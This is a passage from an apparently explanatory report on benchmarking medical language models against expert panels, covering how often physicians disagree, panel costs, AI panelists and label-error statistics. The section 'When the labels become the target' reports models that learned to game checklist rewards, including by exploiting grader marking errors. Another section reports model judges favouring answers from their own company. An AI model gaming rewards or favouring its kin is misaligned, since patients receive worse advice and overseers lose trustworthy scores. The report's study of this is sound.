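| Llama 8B, label and format reward | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| The same, with cited studies | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| With a language model marking the reasoning | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| With the similarity reward | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| Llama 8B trained to copy the labels | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 405B, without this training | 47.0% | 51.7% |

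About 64% of the labels were "usually not appropriate", so a program that always gave that answer would have a macro F1 of roughly 26%. The best small models scored clearly higher, and much of the gain came from giving them the evidence. They also beat a model about 50 times their size on the conditions they had trained on.

On the four new conditions, however, the large model outperformed all of them. Tziakouri and Menolascina suggest that their system could extend the radiologists' reasoning to topics the college has not covered. The results support this only weakly, because a model without the special training did better on new topics, and four conditions are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

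Tziakouri and Menolascina also dropped the cases on which the radiologists had not reached consensus. This gave cleaner labels, but the model was never trained on cases where experts disagreed. A different reward could use the votes the college publishes. For the chest CT that 14 of 18 panelists rated inappropriate, the highest-scoring answer would report roughly that split.

### HealthBench and its physicians' criteria

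OpenAI's HealthBench relies on doctors' judgment in a different form. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians to produce 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria for marking the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks them. Most criteria apply to only one conversation each, but 34 are "consensus criteria" that physicians agreed on for use across many conversations. One type tests whether an answer clearly tells the user to get emergency care.

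Physicians produce these labels by judging whether an answer meets a criterion, not by rating a treatment from 1 to 9 as in the RAND/UCLA method. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually two per case, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore only about 0.36.

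Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause of disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This supports RAND's practice of defining every patient closely before anyone rates them.

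HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, uses questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as having criteria that physicians wrote for each case and a score that adjusts for the length of the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, used a language model and some manual checks to compare its 1,135 criteria with guidelines:

| Result | Criteria |
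|---|---|
| A guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline does not mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline acknowledges a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion is not clinical, for example about format | 150 |

No guideline supports about 11% of the clinical criteria (104 of 985). Some of those criteria may be good judgments for a particular patient. But where a guideline contradicts a criterion, a model could lose points for following the guideline.

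An automated grader can agree well with physicians on average and still produce scores that can't be compared with another grader's. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which agreed with the physicians' HealthBench labels slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another (F1 of 0.698 against 0.672). Yet it scored one OpenAI model 11.6 points higher than OpenAI had reported on the hard questions, and 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. Differences in how the model was run may explain some of these gaps.

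Graders also struggle most with the kind of judgment that "reasonable to defer" requires. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an autograder with the majority view of three physicians and found a kappa of 0.861 overall, but 0.697 for criteria about applying evidence to the patient. Individual physicians reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on those criteria.

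### When the labels become the target

HealthBench is already used to train models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of its conversations for training and kept the other 1,000 for testing. This split prevents a model from scoring well by memorising conversations, but its score will still rise if training has taught it to satisfy the criteria without giving better advice.

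*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with medical checklists in which each item earned points separately. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The trained model wrote answers four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was about burying the referral in verbose text. Length was not the whole problem, since shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the score.

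The cause seems to have been summing the points, which lets easy items make up for a missed decision. When the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases, deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming one more relevant item raised it by 7.3. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward. They then grouped the items so that the model earned credit only if it met every item in a group and avoided a specified failure. The consensus score recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

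Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal even with a strong grader. Three leading AI models used as judges rated the trained model's medical answers better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but rated the original model's answers better on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less relevant.

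With a weaker grader, the model also learned to exploit marking errors. The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, if the criterion was "defer and recheck in six months", a model could learn to say "defer" and leave out the recheck.

A reward based on NOHARM would avoid some of these problems, because it penalises harmful actions and weights severe ones heavily. But precision counts only actions that match the list, so a model could add unlisted recommendations without penalty. The finding that long answers barely affect the rankings may not hold for a model trained to raise its score.

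Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation. They published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. A small model they trained on the public cases scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models on the leaderboard showed this pattern.

Private cases are less useful for detecting a bias learned from the raters. If academic specialists order too many tests, a model trained on their ratings will learn to recommend too many, and will score well on private cases rated by similar specialists. Biased ratings give a model the wrong score when they are used only for scoring, but training on them can affect the advice that patients receive.

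A developer who trains a model on one panel's ratings should therefore test it against a second panel whose members work in other kinds of practice. The developer should also have physicians compare the model's answers with those it gave before this training, without using the list. The training set should include the cases on which experts disagreed, and the developer should reward answers that tell the patient about the disagreement.

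## What panels cost and which cheaper substitutes exist

A developer who tests a model against a second panel has to pay for that panel, and much of the price is doctors' time. Suppose nine panelists each rate 2,332 scenarios twice:

9 × 2,332 × 2 = 41,976 ratings

At an assumed 20 seconds each, the ratings take about 233 hours in total, or 26 hours per panelist, excluding time spent reading the evidence or discussing cases. Each panelist spends 13 of those hours on the second round, which happens at the meeting. A two-day meeting of 16 hours would leave three hours for discussion, which helps explain why lists of more than 2,000 items are so hard to manage.

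### Where the cost arises

Budgets rarely show the full value of panelists' time. Fitch and colleagues report that American panelists have often received a small honorarium, while those in several European countries have taken part enthusiastically without payment, because they see the invitation as an honour and the meeting is usually somewhere pleasant. Doctors may be less willing to accept such terms from a company that wants an answer key for its chatbot. At an assumed $200 an hour, 233 hours of rating would cost about $47,000, plus travel and hotels.

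The evidence review is the other large expense. Full published budgets for RAND/UCLA panels are hard to find, and the closest available figures are for clinical guidelines, which need similar reviews. MDedge's *Large Language Models Cut Time, Cost of Guideline Development* reports that a guideline typically needs 5 to 15 systematic reviews. It also gives a time of more than 60 weeks and a cost of more than $140,000, but it is unclear whether these are for one review or the whole set.

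Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown in *GUIDE*. They timed two teams updating the same question from a 2017 guideline by NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. The question was how best to give people both near and distance vision after cataract surgery. One team worked without AI, and the other used GUIDE, a system of AI agents that does most of the reading and refers problems to two senior specialists.

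| Step | People only | With GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which studies to include | 54 hours | 55 minutes |
| Extracting the data | 76 hours | 38 minutes |
| Grading the evidence | 8 hours | 47 minutes |
| Writing the recommendation | Eight-member committee, three days | Six AI agents and two specialists |
| Whole update | 23 days | 192 minutes |

The team without AI therefore spent 138 hours on the evidence for a single question before its committee met.

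Ratings also need updating. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, compares the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. In those nine months, 283 of the 354 American topics were revised, and 140 of the 354 (about 40%) had substantive clinical changes. Many of those changes would not alter a panel's label, but somebody would have to check them.

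### Using AI for the evidence review

Both cataract teams replaced NICE's advice not to offer multifocal lenses with advice to consider them. Lin and colleagues then asked 15 outside eye specialists to judge the recommendations without knowing who had written them. Eleven agreed with the version written without AI, ten with the GUIDE version and two with NICE's original. This is encouraging, but it covers only one question and a small group of judges.

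GUIDE made more mistakes in tests on cardiology and three other specialties, where it missed 19% of the data it was supposed to extract. The system requests human review when its two extraction agents disagree, so it doesn't flag a number that both miss. When Lin and colleagues removed the human experts and the AI reviewer from an earlier test, the share of recommendations that exactly matched NICE's fell from ten in 12 to six in 12. The agents sometimes classified a trial's treatment assignments as properly hidden just because the report contained the word "sealed".

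An evaluator can use AI for the literature review and still have people do the ratings. This is probably the safest way to save a lot of money, because experts who know the field may notice if the review missed a trial. Replacing most of the panel with AI agents as well would remove that check.

### Panels that never meet

Washington and colleagues tested whether a panel could do all its work by mail. They compared one mail-only panel with three that met in person, for coronary procedures and for hysterectomy. The table shows their kappas alongside those between the in-person panels in the 1998 replication.

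| Label | In-person panels with each other | Mail-only with in-person |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary procedure inappropriate, or not | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Coronary procedure necessary, or not | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate, or not | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Collecting ratings by mail instead of at a meeting changed the labels about as much as convening a different panel did. No coronary scenario was rated appropriate by one method and inappropriate by the other, and only three of 636 hysterectomy scenarios were.

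There was only one mail panel for each procedure, so the higher kappa for hysterectomy does not show that mail panels are better. In the cataract study, the mail panel rated far fewer real operations appropriate than the other two panels did, but it also had different members.

A mail panel saves travel and days away from work, but it does not shorten the rating. Panelists also miss the discussion in which they would discover that a row combines two kinds of patient. That discussion should matter most for a new list. If an earlier panel has met and corrected the list, a later one can probably re-rate it by mail, and Washington and colleagues suggest using mail panels for updates.

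Online panels also avoid travel, and their members can still discuss the items through written comments, as in RAND's ExpertLens system, which Khodyakov and colleagues describe. The evidence on what is lost by not meeting in person is weaker for online panels than for mail panels. RAND's 2011 experiment found a kappa of only 0.36 among four online panels, but those panels were defining a management term, and no in-person panel rated the same items.

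### Rating fewer scenarios

Panels can save much more time by rating fewer scenarios. The 1,020 real operations in the cataract study fell into only 259 of its 2,894 scenarios. Nine panelists could rate those 259 twice in about 26 hours, compared with 289 hours for all 2,894.

Fitch and colleagues say that many later studies have focused on scenarios known to apply to large numbers of patients. Others, they say, keep the full grid because it is hard to know in advance which patients are common, and because panelists may find it easier to rate rows that follow a regular pattern.

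Medical records can help with the first problem, but organisers who choose rows from surgical records could leave out many of the patients for whom deferral is the right advice. The cataract records covered only people who had the operation. A chatbot will also hear from people whose doctors advised against surgery and from people who have not yet seen a doctor.

Other rows can be cut because they differ only in a variable that doesn't affect the decision. For example, Fitch and colleagues suggest that the heart's pumping strength may not affect the decision for a patient with left main disease, in which case panelists need not rate each level of it separately.

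NOHARM instead used fewer raters and rounds. Three physicians rated each action, giving 12,747 ratings, which would take about 71 hours at the same assumed speed. That is less than a third of the time in the first example, but the raters had no meeting where they could correct misunderstandings.

### Predicting the ratings that nobody gave

Regression can fill in some of the missing rows. A statistician fits a formula to the ratings a panel has given, then uses it to estimate the rest. In its simplest form, the formula is

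predicted rating = starting value + effect of artery disease + effect of angina + effect of stress test + …

The Spanish list defines 432 kinds of stable angina patient by combining six variables, which have 6, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 levels. A formula that predicts the panel's ratings from these variables needs 13 numbers: one starting value and 5 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 effects, since each variable's first level serves as the baseline. Letting every pair of variables interact brings the total to 67, still far fewer than 432. A panel might rate 150 well-chosen kinds of patient twice in 15 hours, instead of all 432 in 43 hours.

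This works only if the panel rates similar patients consistently. McDonnell and colleagues found that individual members of the Dutch coronary panel were slightly inconsistent, but that the panel as a whole was very consistent. Averaging the members' ratings evidently removed many of the individual inconsistencies, and a regression similarly averages across neighbouring rows.

The Dutch prostate software used regression to estimate how its own panel would rate a second time. Fitch and colleagues list a European panel that compared treatments for the same condition. Using the Dutch ratings to predict the European panel's ratings would be a harder and more useful test than using them to predict the Dutch panel's own ratings.

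The formula can also miss a real exception. Suppose a procedure is generally a poor choice at high surgical risk, but worth that risk for one combination of artery disease and test results. If the panel never rated that combination, a formula limited to pairs of variables may give the wrong answer. Organisers can check for this by asking the panel to rate a random set of additional combinations and comparing the ratings with the formula's predictions. They need to predict the spread of the ratings as well as the median.

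Regression doesn't help much when the evidence changes, because a formula fitted to ratings from 2017 predicts how that panel would have judged a patient before the ISCHEMIA trial results came out.

### A benchmark made from a reference work

An evaluator can avoid convening a panel by using existing recommendations. In November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues described a benchmark that Google built this way from 436 BMJ Best Practice monographs, each covering one clinical topic. Of these, 354 were American editions and 82 were international editions of the same topics, chosen because their advice differed.

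Google's Gemini models carried out most of the steps. They first turned each treatment section into a decision tree. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, one branch leads to an electric shock to restore the rhythm in unstable patients, and another leads to drugs for stable outpatients. A model then wrote several patient cases for each path, with criteria for marking the answers. Automatic rules and further model checks compared the results with the original text.

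This produced 32,621 cases, from which the researchers took 3,200 for the main benchmark, divided equally among possible diagnoses, tests, treatments and complications. Another 731 pairs test differences between the American and international editions, and 630 cases test recent updates. At 20 seconds per rating, nine panelists would need a total of 320 hours to rate just one action twice in each main case.

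An autograder gives each answer a score from 1, for a dangerous mistake, to 4, for advice that matches the recommendation or is an acceptable alternative. Adherence is the share of answers that score 4. The autograder gave the same score as physicians on 89% of 200 AI-written plans. But the physicians had found a dangerous mistake in only one of those plans, so the comparison barely tests whether the autograder recognises such mistakes.

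Nine primary care doctors also wrote plans for 200 cases, one doctor per case. More than half the cases were outside routine primary care. The doctors' adherence was 50.5% before they saw an AI recommendation and 70.0% after they saw it and could revise their plans. On specialist cases, it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Many plans lost marks for leaving things out, but only 2% of the original plans contained a dangerous mistake, so 50.5% adherence does not mean that half the plans were unsafe.

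Some of the gain may have come from a second look, because no group of doctors revised their plans without AI. Gemini models also wrote the recommendations, extracted the marking criteria and graded the revised plans, so a doctor who copied Gemini's suggestions could score higher because of any preference these models share. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that using one model family throughout could introduce bias.

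Unlike most panels, the paired editions let an evaluator see when the correct answer depends on the country. Without search or guidelines, the Gemini models scored on average 11.1 percentage points lower on the international versions than on the American ones. An evaluator using only American labels would have missed this weakness.

The benchmark measures agreement with written guidance, and BMJ Best Practice uses expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or equivocal. The answer key therefore still includes expert judgment, but without the vote counts that would show how divided the experts were. A RAND panel that split over the man with angina would label his stent "uncertain", but a benchmark drawn from a monograph needs a recommended action to mark answers against.

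This matters especially for deferral. Even when the models had the right section of the monograph, they lost marks partly for deferring or hedging an action that the guideline recommended immediately. The autograder would be right to penalise that in a heart attack, but the same caution might be good advice for a patient whose symptoms barely trouble him.

### Language models as panelists

The cheapest panel would use language models in place of people. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a Delphi process run entirely by language models, though for estimating risks rather than rating treatments. Each model panelist receives a persona, such as a particular kind of expert, and gives an estimate with reasons. A model acting as mediator returns the group's feedback, and the panelists revise their answers.

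Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, reran a Delphi study in which 24 experts had predicted how AI would change pathology by 2030. They put its 180 questions to three models, five times each at three randomness settings. The models reached consensus on 83% to 100% of the questions, compared with 78% for the experts. But a model's median rating matched the experts' on at most 46.7% of the questions.

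High consensus is fairly easy to reach here, because asking one model the same question five times is closer to a test-retest exercise than to a panel. The results are also dated, since the newest model tested was GPT-4o. The original study was freely available online, so the experts' answers may have been in the models' training data.

The closest test to the stent question comes from breast cancer. Every two years, specialists meet at the St. Gallen conference to vote on treatments with ambiguous evidence. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) put 81 of the 2025 questions to four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question.

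The models chose the experts' most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time, with an average of 58.6%, compared with 29.8% for random guessing. On questions with only two options, agreement was 65%, which was not clearly better than a coin toss. Agreement was 75% to 100% where the experts were nearly unanimous and below 50% where they were divided.

So the models matched the experts best on the questions that least needed a panel. But the low figure for divided questions is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because if 45% of the experts chose the most popular answer, an expert picked at random would match it only 45% of the time. A fairer test would compare the models' match rate with that of individual panelists.

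An oncologist on the research team reviewed the 40 questions on which at most two models matched the experts. The models' answers missed or misinterpreted evidence on 18 questions, were defensible on 14, and on eight included a point, consistent with the evidence, that the panel had underweighted. This was one reviewer's opinion, and newer models may miss less evidence, but it shows that a mismatch with a panel is not always the model's mistake.

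*A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* cites an experiment in which panels with both people and models could reach agreement faster. That may be useful for a consensus statement, but in a RAND/UCLA panel, an assistant that removes disagreement could damage the result.

### When the panel and the tested model are alike

Nine language models are also worth fewer than nine opinions if they tend to make the same mistakes. For *n* panelists whose errors all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the average rating is as precise as the average from this many independent panelists:

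*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine model panelists with an assumed correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent panelists. Human panelists also share training and habits, so nine of them are equivalent to fewer than nine independent panelists, but models built from much the same text may overlap more. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* put 31 expert statements to 11 models and does not treat their votes as 11 independent samples because of this overlap.

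The problem becomes worse when a panel of models writes the answer key for a similar model. Suppose each scenario has one of two labels, and the model panel gets 10% of them wrong:

| Model being scored | Truly correct | Its errors | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative of the panel | 90% | The same as the panel's | 100% |
| Unrelated model | 90% | Independent of the panel's | 82% |
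| Better unrelated model | 95% | Independent of the panel's | 86% |

The best model loses to the panel's relative by 14 points, although it gives better advice.

Real models show milder versions of this effect when they judge one another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the scored model's similarity to the judge, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

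*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), a small study, found a similar pattern. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models answered, and models from the same four companies judged whether each answer dealt properly with the missing information. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was, models tended to rate answers from their own company more highly. Excluding same-company judges changed which model appeared safest.

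On a sample of 50 answers, the model judges approved 66% to 84%. One independent clinician approved 52% and the other 70%, so most of the judges were more lenient than both clinicians. But the clinicians differed by 18 percentage points, so a reference standard based on either one alone would also have been unreliable.

Using models from several companies should reduce favouritism, but the models may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge from other vendors. A developer therefore can't show that the models on a panel are independent just by listing the companies that made them.

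The developer can instead have a human panel rate a random sample of the list. Rating 200 of the 2,332 scenarios twice takes about 20 hours, compared with 233 for the full list. If the model panel matches 180 of those 200 labels, its agreement with the human panel across the whole list is probably between 85% and 93%. The developer should check the "inappropriate" labels separately, because they may be rare. If the human panel labeled only ten of the 200 scenarios inappropriate, a model panel that missed all ten could still match 95% of the sample.

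## What panel ratings can show once a model matches the panellists

Once a model is about as accurate as the panelists, their mistakes affect its score as much as its own do.

### How label errors distort a score

Suppose a panel and a model each judge a long list of scenarios as appropriate or not, and that every scenario has a true answer. The panel is right on a share *q* of them and the model on a share *t*, and their mistakes are independent. Their answers match when both are right, which happens on a share *t* × *q*. They also match when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So

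measured agreement = *tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)

With a panel that is right 90% of the time, this gives:

| Model | True accuracy | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the panel | 90% | 82% |
| Nearly perfect | 99% | 89.2% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the panel, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The model is wrong one time in a hundred, but a reader who saw its score of 89.2% would think it was wrong more than one time in ten.

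If you knew *q*, how often the panel is right, you could calculate the model's true accuracy from its score. A score of 86% would mean a true accuracy of 95% if the panel is right 90% of the time, 97% if it is right 88% of the time, and 93% if it is right 92% of the time. Nobody knows *q* that precisely, since the published estimates of panel accuracy come from comparing panels with one another.

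The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, warns of the same problem in its guidance on diagnostic tests. A new test will agree poorly with an imperfect standard if the test is bad, but also if it is better than the standard. The FDA says there is no statistical way to tell which has happened. It asks researchers to report "agreement" in such cases and to avoid the words "sensitivity" and "specificity", which imply that the standard is right.

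### What this does to rankings

Independent mistakes in the labels are a fairly mild problem for a leaderboard because they shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. Each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score. An evaluator would need about 450 scenarios with these labels to reliably distinguish a model that is 95% accurate from one that is 99% accurate, compared with about 290 with perfect labels.

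A model that shares only some of the panel's mistakes can still outrank a more accurate model. Suppose the panel gets 100 of 1,000 scenarios wrong, and a model also gets 100 wrong, including 50 where it makes the same mistake as the panel. The model agrees with the panel on 850 scenarios that both get right and 50 that both get wrong, so it scores 90%. A perfect model would also score 90%, because it would disagree with the panel on the 100 scenarios the panel got wrong. If the first model shared 51 of its 100 mistakes with the panel, it would score 90.2% and rank above the perfect model.

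Models and panellists probably share some mistakes, because models learn from the textbooks and guidelines that specialists read and write. A very high score can therefore be a bad sign. If we have good reason to think a panel is right about 90% of the time, a model that scores 96% against it has probably learned some of the panel's mistakes.

### What this does to training

Random errors by panellists do limited harm in training. If a panel mislabels one in ten similar patients and nothing in the scenarios predicts which ones, a model will match the labels best by giving the correct answer every time, so it can become more accurate than its labels. But the model can learn a consistent bias, such as recommending too many tests.

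Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, measured how bad labels affected scores on MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Older AI models had helped to produce its answer key, and at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or had no computable answer. In one case, the labelling model seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. The old labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

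The researchers then trained two copies of a small model, one on the old labels and one on labels that AI agents had recalculated. On 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves, the copies scored 38.4% and 51.9% respectively. The old and new labels differed most on these cases, so the gap would be smaller on a typical set. The same kind of damage would be harder to find in panel ratings, because a risk score has a correct value that a physician can recalculate, and a judgment about whether it is reasonable to defer a stent does not.

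### Scoring only the scenarios on which experts agree

An evaluator could drop every scenario on which the panel disagreed. The remaining labels should be more accurate, but the score may no longer separate good models from very good ones:

| Truly correct answers | 800 scenarios without disagreement | 200 with disagreement | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |
| Model B | 98% | 85% | 95.4% |

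The two invented models look identical on the remaining 800 scenarios. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review of 318 studies, strongly advises against excluding patients on whom the panel disagrees, because this makes the test look more accurate than it is. Excluding disputed cases also does not correct mistakes that all the panellists share.

The score is still worth reporting as a minimum check, because a model that contradicts nine specialists who agree is probably wrong. The evaluator should also say how many scenarios were left out. The FDA suggests calculating performance twice when test results are unclear, and evaluators could do the same with "uncertain" labels to show how much the score depends on them. Suppose a model matches 700 of the 800 firm labels and calls 140 of the 200 uncertain scenarios appropriate. It scores 84% if all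 the uncertain scenarios count as appropriate and 76% if they all count as inappropriate.

### Scoring against the spread of ratings

The median doesn't show how divided a panel was, so an evaluator could ask the model to predict how the ratings split. For example, five of nine panelists might rate the deferral plan for the man with angina appropriate, three uncertain and one inappropriate. The penalty below is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual splits.

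| | Appropriate | Uncertain | Inappropriate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 56% | 33% | 11% | |
| Model that expects a split | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.003 |
| Model that expects unanimity | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.32 |

Scoring a model against the spread of panel ratings rewards it for reflecting disagreement among specialists, which is useful to patients. It also treats near misses more sensibly than scoring against a single label. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians re-judged whether the choices in 50 clinical cases promoted, violated or were neutral towards particular values. They matched the benchmark's original tags only 70% of the time, but 83% of the disagreements were near misses between "neutral" and one of the other two tags.

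However, the model is now rewarded for predicting opinion. If a new trial has settled the question but the panel's ratings don't yet reflect it, a model that is rightly confident will score lower than one that predicts the old split. Nine panellists also give only a rough estimate of the spread of opinion among specialists. If five of nine favour deferral, the share among all such specialists could plausibly be from 21% to 86%.

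In diagnostic research, only about 5% of the 318 studies asked panelists how certain they were about each patient. A RAND/UCLA panel already collects nine ratings per scenario, so its organisers only have to publish them.

### The model as one more panelist

An evaluator can test whether a model matches the panel as often as a panellist does. The evaluator leaves out one panellist, makes a label from the others' ratings, and scores both the model and the left-out panellist against it. The evaluator then repeats this for each panellist.

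Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, used 78 cases to compare three inexpensive models with a dermatologist left out of a panel of three, scoring each against the other two panellists. By the strictest measure, the best model gave the same leading diagnosis as the two panellists' consensus 29.1% of the time, which is low but about the same as the left-out dermatologist's 28.6%. By the loosest, which required only that one suggested diagnosis appear on either panellist's list, the model scored 68.4% and the dermatologist 74.4%.

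The public data did not show which dermatologist made which diagnosis. Dolphin and Knowles could reconstruct this for only 78 of 318 suitable cases, and those 78 were harder than average.

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compares the model with the experts using a ratio. In one version, a value above 1 means that the model is closer to the average expert than the experts are to each other. In principle, this can show that a model is more accurate than the panellists. If each panellist is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two panellists agree on 74.5% of yes-or-no scenarios, while a perfect model agrees with each of them on 85%, giving a ratio of 1.14.

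But a model can also get a ratio above 1 by always giving the most common specialist opinion. It will then match a randomly chosen specialist at least as often as a second specialist would, even on questions where the most common opinion is wrong.

Experts can also differ widely in how often they agree with the reference labels. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice on cancer treatment based on genetic tests, had two oncologists check 50 of its labels. One agreed with all 50 and the other with 34. This may be partly because one applied the benchmark's definitions strictly while the other went by preferred practice. A model that matched 42 of the labels would score below one oncologist and above the other.

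By the second round of a RAND/UCLA panel, the left-out panellist has spent a day discussing the scenarios with the others, which the model has not done. A fair comparison would use the first-round ratings, or show the model the panel's first ratings and the arguments from the meeting before it rates again.

### Asking a fresh panel to settle disagreements

When a model and a panel disagree, an evaluator can send the scenario to new experts. Diagnostic researchers call this discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to revise a test's score. Its flaw is that no one rechecks the cases on which the test and the standard agreed.

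In the ranking example, the model and the panel disagree on 100 of the 1,000 scenarios. A perfect referee finds that the model was right on 50 of these, and the evaluator adds them to the 900 agreements, which raises the model's score to 95%. This overstates its true accuracy of 90%, because the 50 mistakes it shares with the panel still count as correct. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* confirms that the method usually makes a test look better than it is.

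The remedy is to also send the referee a random sample of the agreed cases, mixed in with the disputed ones so that the referee can't tell them apart. Among 100 agreed cases from this example, a perfect referee would find five or six shared mistakes, but real referees aren't perfect. The FDA says that unless the referee is itself a reference standard, its verdicts provide little or no information about a test's performance. The FDA is right about accuracy figures, but its position seems too strict for correcting the panel's labels, since a second panel can at least find labels that were based on a misreading.

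Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, 2026) tried re-adjudication at a public hospital in South Africa. Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 patients from their records. The researchers then gave the two most senior panels the 20 cases where the panels' diagnoses had differed most from the AI models' consensus. They report that the results favoured the models.

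This is decent evidence that some of the first panels' diagnoses were wrong, and that scoring the models against them was unfair in those cases. It doesn't show that the models were better across all 300 patients, because the senior panels did not review cases on which the models and the first panels agreed. The senior panels also saw both diagnoses before deciding.

A language model would be a cheaper referee. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's problem, showed GPT-5.4 the conflicting ratings from physicians. The model changed its label in 70 of 217 ambiguous cases. In 165 cases, one rating was clearly the most common among the physicians, and the model's final label differed from it in 77 of them. The model was evidently not just adopting the most common rating, but that doesn't mean its labels were better than the physicians'.

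### Do experts correct a mistake or just give in?

When a model disagrees with a panel, a new panel can judge the dispute better if it reads the reasons on each side. The model may cite a trial that the first panel missed. But it may also write a fluent argument for a bad answer, and either could shift the new panel's ratings toward the model's answer.

There are some signs that physicians defer to AI. Ye and colleagues had a physician read an AI critique of seven MedCalc-Bench labels, and he agreed every time that the label was wrong. When physicians calculated answers without seeing the original or AI labels, they matched the new AI labels in 37 of 50 cases (74%). The first physician may have deferred to the critiques, but the cases were different, and someone with a 74% chance of agreeing with each critique would still agree with all seven about 12% of the time. Bergamaschi and colleagues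 cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

Other evidence suggests that clinicians resist AI advice, sometimes too much. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study left out many appropriate actions that their AI assistant had suggested. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a Kenyan trial in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 serious warnings from an AI assistant. The panel judged 92% of the warnings definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

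These figures don't show how a panel would behave, because they come from busy clinicians who, unlike panelists, don't have time to read an argument. The Kenyan panel had also read the AI's warnings before judging them, so some of its high approval could be deference.

Diagnostic researchers have a partial solution. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues reviewed 81 studies in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) and found two in which the panel made each diagnosis twice, first without the result of the test under study and then with it. A panel on the man with angina could rate deferral, read the arguments for and against it, and rate it again. The organisers would present both sides in the same format and at similar length, without saying which side came from the model.

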